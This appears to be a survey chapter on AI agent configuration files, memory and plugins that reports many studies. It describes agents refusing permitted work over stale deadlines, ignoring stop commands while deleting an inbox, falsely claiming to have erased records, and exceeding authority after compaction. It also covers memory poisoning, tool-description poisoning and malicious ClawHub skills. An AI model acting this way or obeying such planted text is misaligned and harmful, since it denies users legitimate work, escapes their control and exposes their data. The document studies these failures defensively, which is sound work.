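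Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, tracked 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 repositories. The number of instructions in a file grew by an average of 226% over the file's lifetime. The median file ended with 39 instructions.

Chakrabarti's explanation is that anyone can add an instruction, but deleting one safely requires knowing why it is there. A maintainer who doesn't know the reason has to remove the instruction and see what breaks. This test can mislead when two instructions cover the same requirement, because the old failure returns only if both are removed. A complete check would have to try every combination, which for 39 instructions means 2³⁹, or about 550 billion.

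This leads to a simple model of growth in which the chance that somebody still knows the reason for an instruction shrinks by a constant proportion with each commit, and the chance of deletion shrinks with it. Deletion becomes unlikely so quickly that a share *S* of the instructions is never deleted. If maintainers add *A* instructions per commit, the file holds roughly *A* × *S* × *t* of them after *t* commits, and it keeps growing even if the project's needs stay the same. Chakrabarti fitted the model to the repositories and estimated that *S* is 74.5% and that the chance of somebody knowing the reason halves every 3.1 commits.

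The model leaves out wholesale rewrites, though two-thirds of the lost instructions disappeared in commits that removed at least three-quarters of a file. Files then started growing again, and the 52 that Chakrabarti examined closely grew faster than before. These histories fit the explanation better than the alternatives Chakrabarti tested, but they can't prove what maintainers remembered.

In a separate experiment, Chakrabarti had AI maintainers reconstruct a hidden set of requirements over 51 rounds, with or without comments recording why they had added each instruction. Later maintainers could read the comments, but the agent doing the work never received them. The files ended up 211.3% larger than the reference version without comments and 1.4% larger with them. Both groups' files met 44% of the requirements, compared with 85.6% for the original instructions.

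A small test on 11 real instruction files was more encouraging. Agents followed 42.1% of the applicable instructions with the original files, 37.5% with the projects' own rewrites, and 44.2% after an AI maintainer pruned the originals with the help of reconstructed comments. Owners can easily note the reason for a rule when they add it, although fewer than 1% of the instructions in the repositories included a reason.

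Growth is one of six "configuration smells" that dos Santos and colleagues catalogued. In software engineering, a smell is a sign of a likely problem, not proof of one. They took the six smells from 14 articles of practical advice and looked for them in 100 popular projects. They counted two of the smells automatically, by length and by number of commits. For the other four, a language model flagged candidates and one of the researchers checked them.

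| Smell | What it means | Flagged | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lint leakage | Rules that an automatic style checker already enforces | 62 | 58 |
| Context bloat | A file of 200 lines or more | 42 | Counted by length |
| Skill leakage | Instructions for rare tasks that load in every session | 35 | 29 |
| Conflicting instructions | Rules in one file that contradict each other | 28 | 16 |
| Init fossilization | A file with no changes after its first commit | 24 | Counted by commits |
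| Blind reference | A pointer to another document with no explanation of its purpose | 16 | 14 |

One instruction file listed `packages/ui/components` as the place for new components and, further down, listed `packages/components`. The model used to detect such conflicts was wrong almost half the time, so an owner shouldn't let an automatic detector delete rules.

Dos Santos and colleagues counted how common the smells were but did not test whether they made agents perform worse. McMillan's experiment gives some reason to doubt that they do, since neither a 500-line file nor a contradiction in a second file measurably reduced compliance. Long files still have drawbacks, because the harness sends the text in every session and a person has to read it to find the rule that is wrong.

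### Instructions that go out of date

Drift is a growing mismatch between what a file describes and what the software now does. It can affect any written part of an agent, including a skill's instructions, which can stop matching the skill's own scripts. Estimates of how common drift is depend on what researchers count. Ghimire and Damian checked 41,090 mentions of files and folders in the instruction files of 3,346 projects, and estimate that 2.2% were wrong. The rate was 3.5% for READMEs, which describe projects to human readers. They also cite an earlier study by Treude and Baltes, which found outdated references to code in 23% of 356 repositories. That study measured the share of repositories with at least one outdated reference, not the share of references that were outdated, so the two results are compatible.

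More than half of the wrong paths in the instruction files had never been correct. Some named folders that were planned but never created. When a correct path became outdated, developers or their agents fixed it in 61% of cases, usually in the same commit that moved the code. The others tended to stay uncorrected, and had been wrong for a median of 59 days when observation ended. The best times to check an instruction file are therefore when it is written and whenever a commit moves or renames something it mentions.

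File paths are the easiest part of an instruction file to check, because a program can test whether each path exists. Instruction files also describe what scripts do, which decisions still stand and when jobs run. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* examined how this wider range of statements goes out of date in one heavily used collection of files.

### Six weeks of failures in one harness

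The collection covered Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's job search, language study and personal administration. Three agent tools edited it every day under shared rules. From 4 September to 15 October 2026, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recorded every agent failure that seemed likely to recur, and its fix. The final list has 118 failures, including three from outside those dates.

Stale documentation was the largest group, with 48 failures, followed by wrong facts stated by an agent, with 20. But 35 of the 48 documentation failures were found on a single day, when Hassanzadeh Aliabadi ran two audits of the whole collection. Excluding that day, stale documentation accounts for 13 of 83 failures. It was clearly a recurring problem, but its lead over the other kinds of failure depends on how hard somebody looked for it.

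Automatic checks stopped particular kinds of drift, but others followed. After Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a check for files that have to change together, the agents left outdated counts of skills and scripts. Once a check covered those counts, references to renamed scripts turned up. Each new kind of drift appeared within nine days of the previous check being added.

The rules also grew. AGENTS.md went from 916 words to 3,543 in two weeks, until a check capped its size. Much of the text then moved into skills and folder-level files, and the total kept rising. A manual clean-up cut the total by 32%, but it then grew 27% by the end of the study.

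Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also tested how well a language model could find drift. Each month, a read-only agent checked the documentation against the files and their history. The test used an older copy of the collection with 47 known stale statements and 20 planted errors. One audit with Claude Sonnet 5.5 found about half of the known stale statements on average, and three audits together found 64%. Claude Opus 5.5 found 41% per audit, possibly because it left the reading to a smaller model. At least 93% of the findings in every audit were correct, so an owner can take them seriously, but a clean report is weak evidence that the documentation is up to date.

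Even these figures may be too favourable, because an earlier AI audit had already found 22 of the 47 statements. The models also did better on the planted errors, and Sonnet found 80% of them. They were good at spotting a schedule or name that another file contradicted, but they usually missed wrong descriptions of what a script did. All nine audits missed the same 12 real statements.

The last part of the study was the set of five replays described earlier. They ran in copies of the collection from just before each fix, and again with only that fix added, three times per version:

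- **Stale counts.** This was the mistake that returned in every run without its automatic check. With the check, Sonnet 5.5 corrected the totals in both of the runs that it completed.
- **A reversed decision.** An agent had once quoted an old decision that a later log entry overturned. Sonnet 5.5 read the latest entry first in all six runs, with or without the written rule telling it to.
- **Forbidden punctuation.** Sonnet 5.5 put no em-dashes in a cover letter in any run. The written ban was present throughout, so the replay tested only the automatic check.
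- **A destructive reset.** An agent had once wiped uncommitted notes. No run attempted the dangerous command, so the guard that should block it had nothing to do.
- **Inflated time estimates.** Sonnet 5.5 refused the task in all six runs. Old deadlines in the copied files looked imminent, and a skill told the agent to question less important work when a deadline was near.

The reversed decision is the only case in which the newer model no longer seemed to need a written rule. In the refusals, by contrast, a written instruction stopped the work because of dates that no longer applied. With the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, the written rule on time estimates made no difference. The model overestimated by at least a factor of two in two of three runs, both with the rule and without it.

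Hassanzadeh Aliabadi designed the system, wrote most of the fixes, chose the failures to replay and judged the results. Three runs can easily miss a mistake that happens one time in ten, and even the clearest result, three failures in three runs against none in two, could be chance. Most of the original mistakes also involved models other than the one used in the main replays, so their absence may have nothing to do with progress between versions. The 30 main replays took only ten minutes and cost about $3.55. Such tests can help an owner decide whether to drop a rule about punctuation, but three runs without a failure don't justify removing a guard against deleting files.

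### Security rules are uncommon

Averaged over the four formats of instruction file that Shanto and colleagues studied, only 29.9% of files had a section on security or secrets such as passwords, while 71.0% had instructions for building or running the software. The share with a security section was 36.3% for AGENTS.md and 21.5% for the rule files of the editor Cursor. In the recorded edits, developers added 116 security headings and removed 18.

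None of these studies measured whether a security section makes an agent safer. Gloaguen and colleagues leave the question to later research. McMillan's results suggest caution, because an agent that leaves a harmless comment out of a third of functions could also forget a rule about passwords, and one lapse may expose them. Chakrabarti advises exempting security and other safety rules from automatic pruning.

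Checks for secrets also have gaps. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's collection, an agent removed a personal identifier from a file but then included the identifier in the change log entry about the removal. The automatic scanner for secrets did not cover that log.

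## Agent memory and agents that change themselves

Most changes to an instruction file are deliberate, but an agent writes most of its own memory as it works, often without asking. An owner can therefore change an agent through its memory without meaning to, and a stranger can also change it this way.

### The memory cycle and what a user can change

Memory works as a cycle in which the agent writes something down, the harness stores it, a later session retrieves it and the model acts on it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four routes by which information enters memory. The agent may obey an explicit instruction to remember something, follow a standing policy such as saving whatever seems important, or save a summary when a conversation ends or grows too long. Some agents also turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. In the last three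 cases, the model chooses what to keep from everything in the context, including web pages and other people's emails. A user can narrow the standing policy, for instance by telling the agent to save only what the owner has said.

OpenClaw stores its memory as text in a curated file, MEMORY.md, and in daily logs. The owner can correct or delete entries in a text editor, copy in another agent's files, or have several agents share one store. Copying and sharing let an agent use what another has already learned, but they also pass on the other agent's mistakes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, lists this spread of mistakes between agents as a failure of shared stores.

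Some systems also condense old entries to save space. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites tests of 49 combinations of memory system and model. In 48 of them, condensing kept a claim but dropped the limits its source had placed on its use. For example, "the agent may pay a supplier early if the finance team agrees" could become "the agent may pay a supplier early". Labelling each entry with how much authority it carried eliminated the unauthorised actions that had resulted.

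Agents also differ in how they retrieve memories. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, loads its memory into the context at the start of every session. In the version of OpenClaw that Dash and colleagues tested, the agent had to call a search tool to see stored memories, although files such as USER.md load every time. A user can make the agent less likely to miss an important entry by moving it from a log into a file that always loads, but a wrong entry in that file affects every session.

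When the model acts, its context includes text retrieved from memory, with no reliable sign of where that text came from. A user can tell the agent to treat memories with caution, or set permissions in the harness, which apply regardless of what the memories contain.

### Planted text that returns as trusted memory

In memory poisoning, an attacker puts text where the agent will read it, such as a web page or an email, and the agent saves it to memory. Ordinary prompt injection works only while the hostile text is in the context, whereas a poisoned memory returns in later sessions and the agent treats it as existing knowledge, even if the original source is gone.

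Dash and colleagues tested OpenClaw and Hermes on 3,240 cases, each with one planted message in the material for an everyday task. They checked whether the message reached the agent's memory, then made a related request in a new session. On average, the message entered OpenClaw's memory in 34% of cases and Hermes's in 67%. Once stored, it influenced the later session in 17% of cases for OpenClaw and 65% for Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

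Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to how freely Hermes uses its memory. It has a broader policy on what to save, starts condensing at only 2,200 characters and loads memories automatically. These features are meant to help with long tasks, but an owner who adds them to another agent may also make it easier to poison. Both agents used the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, which suggests that the harness caused the difference. But the experiment compared whole programs rather than individual features, and other models could give different rates.

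The hardest attacks to detect contain no command. For example, a document might state a false company procedure as fact, and the agent saves it because it looks useful. OpenClaw stored only 8% of such statements, but Hermes stored 65%. The best of four prompt-injection filters caught 84% of attacks with visible warning signs, such as explicit commands, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records. Retraining or adapting the filters for memory poisoning helped little. Dash and colleagues recommend recording the source of each memory entry and limiting what outside material can add.

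An agent may also retrieve a poisoned entry without acting on it. *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (2026) tested several agent frameworks with the same retrieval system, which found the planted entry 82.3% of the time. The attack's success rate ranged from 45.1% of tests with OpenClaw to 49.3% with LangGraph.

The damage one memory entry can do depends on the agent's job. Hossain, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *The Containment Gap*, audited three frameworks for building agents and found that none had a built-in check on memory entries. LangChain and AutoGPT stored entries without validating them. OpenAI's Agents SDK had no memory system, so developers who added one also had to supply the checks.

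They then built a simulated government benefits agent on LangChain, using a small model, Qwen2.5 3B. At the 11th of 40 claims, they added a false policy note to its memory, telling it to deny low-income applicants from one region. After that, the agent wrongly denied every eligible applicant from that region, and the region's wrongful denial rate reached 88.9%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o also followed the false note every time. Under more complicated eligibility rules, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still decided 92.5% of all claims correctly, but wrongly denied 75% of eligible applicants from the targeted region. Someone who monitored only overall accuracy could easily miss this.

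The researchers inserted the note themselves, so their experiment measures the damage a poisoned entry does, not how likely one is to get into memory. A short program that checked entries before storage stopped the attack on four of the five models tested and greatly reduced it on the fifth. However, the program looked for known patterns of wording, so an attacker might get past it by phrasing the note differently.

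Such attacks also happen outside the laboratory. *Bad Memory* (2026) cites a campaign in which malicious skills on ClawHub poisoned the SOUL.md and MEMORY.md files of the agents that installed them.

### Safety instructions lost when a conversation is shortened

An agent can also lose a safety instruction without being attacked. When an agent used by Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta, began deleting emails without waiting for her approval, she blamed the compaction of a long conversation. According to Fortune, the agent had worked well for weeks in a test inbox before she gave it access to her real one.

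A screenshot from Yue's post, reproduced by Willison, shows the agent running commands to delete everything older than 15 February that was not on its list of messages to keep. She told it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m., but it continued. Fortune reported that the agent deleted her entire inbox, which the screenshot does not show. Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake", but weeks of careful testing could not have revealed the fault if the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

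Her explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. In a follow-up reproduced in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue wrote that she had already deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files. She did not yet know whether she had missed one. VelvetShark's *OpenClaw memory masterclass* points to an earlier cause: her instruction existed only in the conversation. If she had put it in a file that loads every session, it would have been available after compaction, though the model could still have ignored it.

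*The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested the effect of losing such an instruction. Agents received either the full context, a shortened version that kept the limits on their task, or a shortened version without them. Agents never exceeded their authority when they had the limits, but did so in 87% of tests when they didn't. The tests covered four areas selected because they produced many failures, so 87% is not a typical failure rate. But the comparison shows that shortening a conversation need not be dangerous if the limits are kept.

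Estimates of how often users' constraints survive compaction vary widely. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) found that at most 28.6% of side constraints survived in one set of coding tasks. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that about 81% survived, based on 269 constraints from 44 real coding sessions. The higher figure includes specifications of what to build, which a summary of the task would be expected to keep. Instructions about how to work and what not to do disappeared about six times as often as specifications.

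Asking the model to keep constraints in its summary does not reliably preserve them. In another test in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, the summary prompt included an explicit instruction to keep them, but GPT-5.3-Codex still dropped all three of the task's rules against cheating in 80% of compactions. Claude Opus 4.6 never dropped all three, but lost an average of 0.51 rules per compaction.

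A better method is to extract the constraints in a separate step and keep them outside the summary. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, this preserved most constraints in tests where ordinary compaction kept 17%. Another option is to shorten the context by replacing old tool results with placeholders instead of summarizing. On SWE-bench Verified, agents solved as many tasks this way as with summaries, at lower cost. Protecting constraints also guards against deliberate attacks. *Governance Decay* (2026) describes how an attacker, without adding a malicious instruction, can cause compaction to delete a legitimate rule.

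### Corrections that do not reach every copy

Some harnesses let an agent start sub-agents to do parts of a job, and may give them a copy of its memory. If the parent later corrects an entry, the copies do not change. A sub-agent given a customer's old address will keep using it, and may write it back to a shared store after the parent has removed it.

The closest measurements concern agents with a single memory store. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which facts changed over time. Once earlier facts had reversed, agents that only added entries did worse than agents with no memory, while withdrawing contradicted entries kept answers accurate. A sub-agent with an outdated copy of its parent's memory is much like an agent that never withdraws entries, so it could also do better with no memory. *Always-On Agents* names two safeguards, making deletions reach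 every copy and keeping records that allow changes to be traced and reversed. Neither work reports how often sub-agents act on memories that their parent has corrected.

A harness can avoid outdated copies by giving sub-agents a link to one shared document. But then a single bad edit reaches every sub-agent. A researcher exploited this kind of link in *Agents of Chaos*.

### Two weeks of attacks on agents with editable files

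*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in February 2026 in which twenty AI researchers interacted with six OpenClaw agents and tried to break them. Each agent ran continuously on its own virtual machine, with 20 gigabytes of storage, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. All six had unrestricted use of the command line and could edit any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions. The paper covers eleven main cases, most of them failures, and several attacks that the agents resisted. Memory or editable files were central to four of the failures.

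In the most elaborate case, a researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file, but the researcher could still edit the document. The researcher added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in particular ways, and later a list of banned members. Ash refused the holiday instructions about half the time at first, but eventually complied with all of them after the researcher reworded them. It tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down, removed people from the server and shared the link with other agents unprompted. Checking Ash's memory file for changes would not have revealed the new instructions, because the file contained only the link.

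Another attacker changed their Discord display name to match the name of Ash's owner. This failed in the original channel because Ash noticed that the permanent user ID was different. It worked in a new private channel, where Ash could not see the earlier conversation and had no record of its suspicions. On the attacker's instructions, Ash deleted the files containing its memory, persona and tool settings, and accepted new instructions about who was in charge.

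A third researcher complained that Ash had named them in a public post, and demanded larger and larger concessions. Ash removed the researchers' names from MEMORY.md and its daily logs and said that the record was gone. But the names were still in the current session's context, and another researcher noticed the contradiction. An agent's report that it has forgotten something is therefore poor evidence. *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for poisoned memories and their repair, checks the stored data rather than relying on the agent's report or its delete commands.

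In the remaining case, the agents Doug and Mira agreed to remember all their conversations with someone other than their owner. Without telling the owner, each created a file that grew with every exchange. The researcher then sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes, and the mail server stopped working after the tenth. The memory files show that a stranger can use up an owner's storage through ordinary conversation, but the attachments are the more likely cause of the server failure.

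Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen, and one example is enough for that. Their cases cannot show how often the failures happen, especially since the researchers did not document every failed attack. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. The set-up also went against OpenClaw's security advice against letting untrusted people message an agent directly. Three of the four memory cases involved Ash, which ran on Kimi K2.5. The study had no comparison group, so we cannot tell how much of the trouble came from that model, from OpenClaw or from the broad permissions.

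### Agents that learn the wrong lessons

Some owners deliberately let an agent improve itself from experience. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied how this can go wrong without an attacker, a problem they call misevolution. They tested changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows).

In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and recorded strategies from its attempts. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code. With the strategies in its context, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4% and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, although the model itself had not changed. The experiment compared this agent with one that had no memory, so it does not show whether these particular strategies weakened the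 refusals or whether any long text about coding would have.

Another experiment simulated 100 rounds of customer service with Qwen2.5-72B. The agent's behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. The researchers ran only ten test queries every ten rounds, so the measurements are coarse, but the logs support their explanation.

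Changing the workflow also made an agent less safe. After 20 rounds of automatic optimisation on programming problems, its refusal rate for requests to write harmful code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. In the new workflow, the agent made three attempts and combined them into one answer, but for harmful requests the combining step could favour the most detailed attempt, which was also the most dangerous. Models trained on data they had generated also became less safe, but gradually.

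To test tool reuse, the researchers gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. The agent could create a tool for the first task, which was harmless, and reuse it in the second, which was more sensitive. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely, because the tool was flawed or the agent used it without the necessary checks.

Simple warnings helped only partly. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat memories as references instead of rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

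Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the memory and tool tests on 11 newer models. Several people worked on both studies, so the repetition is not fully independent. The memory test had 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a prepared history of actions and the feedback they had received.

The effect was strongest in customer service. Without the history, ten models never acted unsafely and the eleventh did so in 10% of cases, but with the history, ten models acted unsafely in 90% or 100% of cases. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4.5, took no unsafe actions in any of the four fields, so this kind of failure is not inevitable. The sales results are harder to interpret because ten models acted unsafely in 40% to 80% of cases even without the history.

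Claude Sonnet 4.5 did less well with tools. It reused them unsafely in 40% of tests, and a safety reminder made no difference. Rates across all 11 models ranged from 24% to 56%. The researchers prepared the histories used in the memory tests, so those results show how an agent responds to misleading experience, but not how often ordinary work produces it.

### Self-modification on Moltbook

In another experiment in the same report, self-modification did not make agents less safe. Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents use Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, for 48 hours. The agents, which ran on four different models, could read and write posts and change their own files. Their initial SOUL.md files gave security low, medium or high priority. Agents running MiniMax-M2.1 rewrote this file especially often, while those running weaker models mostly read posts and left it unchanged. Agents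 whose initial file gave security high priority also tended not to change it.

The researchers then took the SOUL.md that the MiniMax agent had developed from the medium starting file and gave it to all four models. They tested each model on 30 prompt-injection attacks before and after the change. The attacks were hidden in web pages, for example in text that human visitors could not see.

| Model | Successful attacks before, out of 30 | Successful attacks after, out of 30 |
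|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 | 10 |

None of the models became more vulnerable, and the total number of successful attacks fell from 35 to 24. MiniMax and the larger Qwen model each had one fewer, which could easily be chance. The smaller Qwen model's fall from 16 to 10 is better evidence of an improvement, though the test was small.

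Liu and colleagues think the agents became more cautious because of what they read. Of the 100 most popular posts on Moltbook, 34 discussed safety awareness. The researchers attribute this unusually large share to human interference. A forum that encouraged agents to trust strangers might have had the opposite effect.

That also helps explain why the result differs from those of the misevolution experiments. In the customer-service tests, the agent's history linked unsafe actions with good ratings. On Moltbook, the agents read many discussions of security, and nothing in the experiment specifically rewarded them for giving in to attacks. The two tests also measured different kinds of safety, so an agent that has learned to distrust instructions on web pages may still give customers refunds they should not get.

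The changes also differed. The Moltbook test covered only SOUL.md, not accumulated experiences, tools or workflows. Three of the four models received a file that another model's agent had written, so for them the experiment tested importing a persona, not self-modification. The researchers also didn't compare the agent-written file with a security-conscious one written by a person, which might have worked just as well.

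OpenClaw agents stored what they learned on Moltbook in six forms: the current context, new text files, logs, Python code, SOUL.md and skills. Liu and colleagues tested only SOUL.md because the others were hard to reproduce, but an owner who monitors only that file would miss changes stored in the other five. Saving dated copies of the whole workspace would catch more of the changes and let the owner undo them. Owners also need to repeat their safety tests while the agent keeps learning, since the customer-service agent would have passed every test before round 60. Owners can put settings that should never change where the agent cannot edit them.

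## Adding tools, skills and plugins

Installing an add-on puts another author's text into the model's context, and usually gives that author's code some access to the owner's computer or data. The text can lead the model to misuse tools it already has, and the code can do damage without involving the model.

### What happens after installation

*On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins* (Hereiz, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Code loads a plugin. At first the context holds only the name and description of each skill. When a description fits the user's task, the harness loads the skill's full instructions, and the model may then run the skill's scripts. A plugin can also contain hooks, which are shell commands that run at set points, such as after every file edit, whether or not the model would have chosen to run them. Some skills, such as NanoClaw's, change the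 agent's own program.

An MCP server supplies a name, a description and a list of inputs for each of its tools. Shi, Fu and colleagues point out in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) that the model receives only this text, not the code behind it. A tool described as converting web pages to plain text could also send a copy of each page to a stranger, and the model could not detect it.

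Where the code runs determines what it can reach. As Padilla explains in *Exposed by Design* (2026), a local MCP server runs under the user's own account and can read the user's files. A remote server runs on its operator's machine, so it cannot open files on the user's disk, but it receives whatever the agent sends it. The operator can also change its code without touching the user's computer. Scripts in OpenClaw's skills run outside any sandbox by default, as TechRadar's *Moltbot is now OpenClaw* warned early on.

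In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions to the model in a tool's description. For example, the attacker might add an instruction to a calculator's description to read a file of passwords before doing any sums and include the contents in the request to the calculator. The description is in the model's context as soon as the tool's server connects, so it can influence the model even during a task that doesn't need the calculator.

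Researchers have shown many times that attacks using poisoned tool descriptions work, but they seem to be rare in public servers. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, searched the code of 14,353 MCP servers for poisoned descriptions and found none. By the usual formula, the true rate should be below about 0.03%. That limit is probably too low, because the scanner recovered tool descriptions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories. Counting only those repositories raises it to about 0.09%. The scanner also looked for known patterns of wording, so it would have missed a well-disguised instruction.

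Misleading text is easier to find in skills. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious skills, includes two that redefine what the agent is. Their instructions describe an "Autonomous Digital Sovereign Agent" that expands and adapts, and a helper script rewrites the agent's prompt to match.

A skill can be harmful even when neither its instructions nor its code looks harmful alone. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for editing PowerPoint files whose instructions end with a mandatory backup step. The step runs a short script that uploads a file to a fixed web address. Backup instructions and upload scripts both have many legitimate uses, so only someone who reads the two together will see that the skill sends every presentation the agent edits to a server unknown to the user.

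### Malicious, vulnerable and neglected add-ons

A malicious add-on is designed to harm the person who installs it. A vulnerable one comes from an honest author but contains a mistake that somebody else can exploit. A neglected one no longer fits the software around it, or its own parts no longer fit each other, because nobody has kept it up to date.

The owner has to remove malware from the machine and should replace every password and key it could have read. A flaw in an add-on needs a fix, normally from its author. If the author has lost interest, the owner has to repair the add-on or find another one.

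Markdownify, an MCP server that converts web pages to text, is a legitimate tool with a dangerous flaw. It originally checked only that a request included an address, so an attacker who could influence the agent's request could make the server fetch pages from its own private network, which outsiders cannot normally reach. A contributor added a filter that blocked private addresses, but a user later pointed out that attackers could still get around it.

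Malice can be hard to tell from carelessness, so any count of malicious skills depends on where the person counting draws the line. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, rechecked 157 skills that an earlier study had confirmed as malicious. They judged 95 to be malicious and 34 to be harmless. The other 28 either carried a risk without any sign of bad intent or had content whose purpose was unclear, such as unexplained scrambled code.

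### Malware on ClawHub

The best-documented malicious add-ons are skills that attackers published on ClawHub in early 2026. The researcher Paul McCarty counted 386 between 1 and 3 February, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw*. They were disguised as cryptocurrency trading tools, whose users are likely to have something worth stealing. Other researchers found fake YouTube and Google Workspace tools, and skills with names such as "clawhubb" that caught people who mistyped.

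Most of the attacks relied on persuading the user to run a program or command. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026) describes the usual method. The skill had professional-looking documentation with a "Prerequisites" section that listed another program to install first. Windows users downloaded a password-protected archive containing a program that recorded their keystrokes. Mac users copied a command from a code-sharing site and pasted it into the Terminal. The command fetched a script, which fetched a second script that installed Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. Atomic Stealer collects browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys that give access to other computers.

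None of this required a flaw in OpenClaw. McCarty compared it to ClickFix, a trick in which a web page persuades visitors to run a command themselves. A few skills instead hid the attack inside otherwise working code. One sent the agent's stored credentials to an outside address, and two opened a back door that let an attacker run commands on the computer.

Attackers could publish malicious skills easily. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) notes that publishing a skill required only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old. Nobody checked the publisher's identity. Attackers also inflated download counts and ratings so that their skills appeared above legitimate ones. McCarty found that the skills of one user, hightower6eu, had almost 7,000 downloads, but this is a poor estimate of the number of victims because the count may have been inflated. Nobody has published a count of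 the people who lost data or money.

McCarty said that he contacted the OpenClaw team several times and that Steinberger replied that he was too busy to deal with the problem. ClawHub then added a way for users to report skills, and Steinberger later announced a partnership with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service owned by Google. According to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*, VirusTotal scans each published skill, partly with a language model that examines what the skill does. ClawHub approves skills that look harmless, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It also has all active skills rescanned every day.

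Steinberger called the scanning "one layer" of defence and said more would follow. Scanning cannot reliably catch prompt injection, because a harmful instruction in ordinary language may look like a useful one. Many of the February skills contained no malware themselves but pointed to malware stored elsewhere, which an attacker can replace after the skill has passed its scan.

### Why the counts differ

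Reports of the ClawHub attacks give very different totals. The updated Koi figure below comes from *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), and the others come from the works already mentioned.

| Counted by | Date in 2026 | Malicious skills | Basis of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | 1 February | 341 | An audit of 2,857 ClawHub skills |
| Paul McCarty | 1–3 February | 386 | ClawHub skills that shared one control server |
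| Antiy CERT | By 5 February | At least 1,184 | Skills from twelve publisher accounts |
| Koi Security | Later update | 824 | ClawHub after further growth |
| Zhao and colleagues | 20 April | 627 | A snapshot of 66,157 ClawHub skills |
| *MalSkillBench* | June | 703 | Skills collected from public ClawHub repositories |

These totals overlap, so adding them together would count some skills twice. Koi and McCarty examined the same campaign, known as ClawHavoc, within days of each other, and 335 of Koi's 341 skills used the fake-prerequisite method. Their totals differ by only 45, which the different days and methods could easily explain.

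Antiy's figure is much larger, partly because attackers kept publishing. It may also include repeated or deleted skills, since Antiy grouped its cases by publisher and attributed 677 to a single account. The Antiy and Koi reports do not share enough detail to fully explain the difference.

When Yang and colleagues removed identical copies from the 703 skills in *MalSkillBench*, only 193 remained, and they confirmed 148 of those as malicious. The full count of 703 is more useful to someone browsing the registry, since each copy is another chance to install malware, while 148 is a better guide to how many different attacks a scanner has to recognise.

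Definitions also differ. Zhao and colleagues cite an audit in which the security company Snyk examined 3,984 skills from ClawHub and another registry. Snyk found at least one security problem in 1,467 of them and confirmed a malicious payload in 76. Reporting the larger number as malware would overstate the confirmed cases almost twentyfold.

The share of malicious skills appears to have fallen sharply, from about 12% in Koi's first audit to just under 1% in the April snapshot. But the registry grew more than twentyfold between the two, and Zhao and colleagues confirmed only skills that their own scanner had flagged. It is therefore unclear how much of the fall came from better screening.

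### ClawHub's scanners in late 2026

Malicious skills kept appearing after the VirusTotal partnership began. Zhao and colleagues' 627 malicious skills were in the registry in April, though only 23 were still identifiable there by 15 July. In June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported new cases, including two programs for stealing data from Macs. The same week, *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reported scope squatting, in which somebody registers a publisher name that users would associate with another person or company.

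By November, ClawHub was using three scanners, according to Yang and colleagues: its own set of fixed rules, NVIDIA's SkillSpector and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard. Their list does not include VirusTotal, although *ClawHub Security Signals* was still comparing VirusTotal's verdicts with those of other scanners in June.

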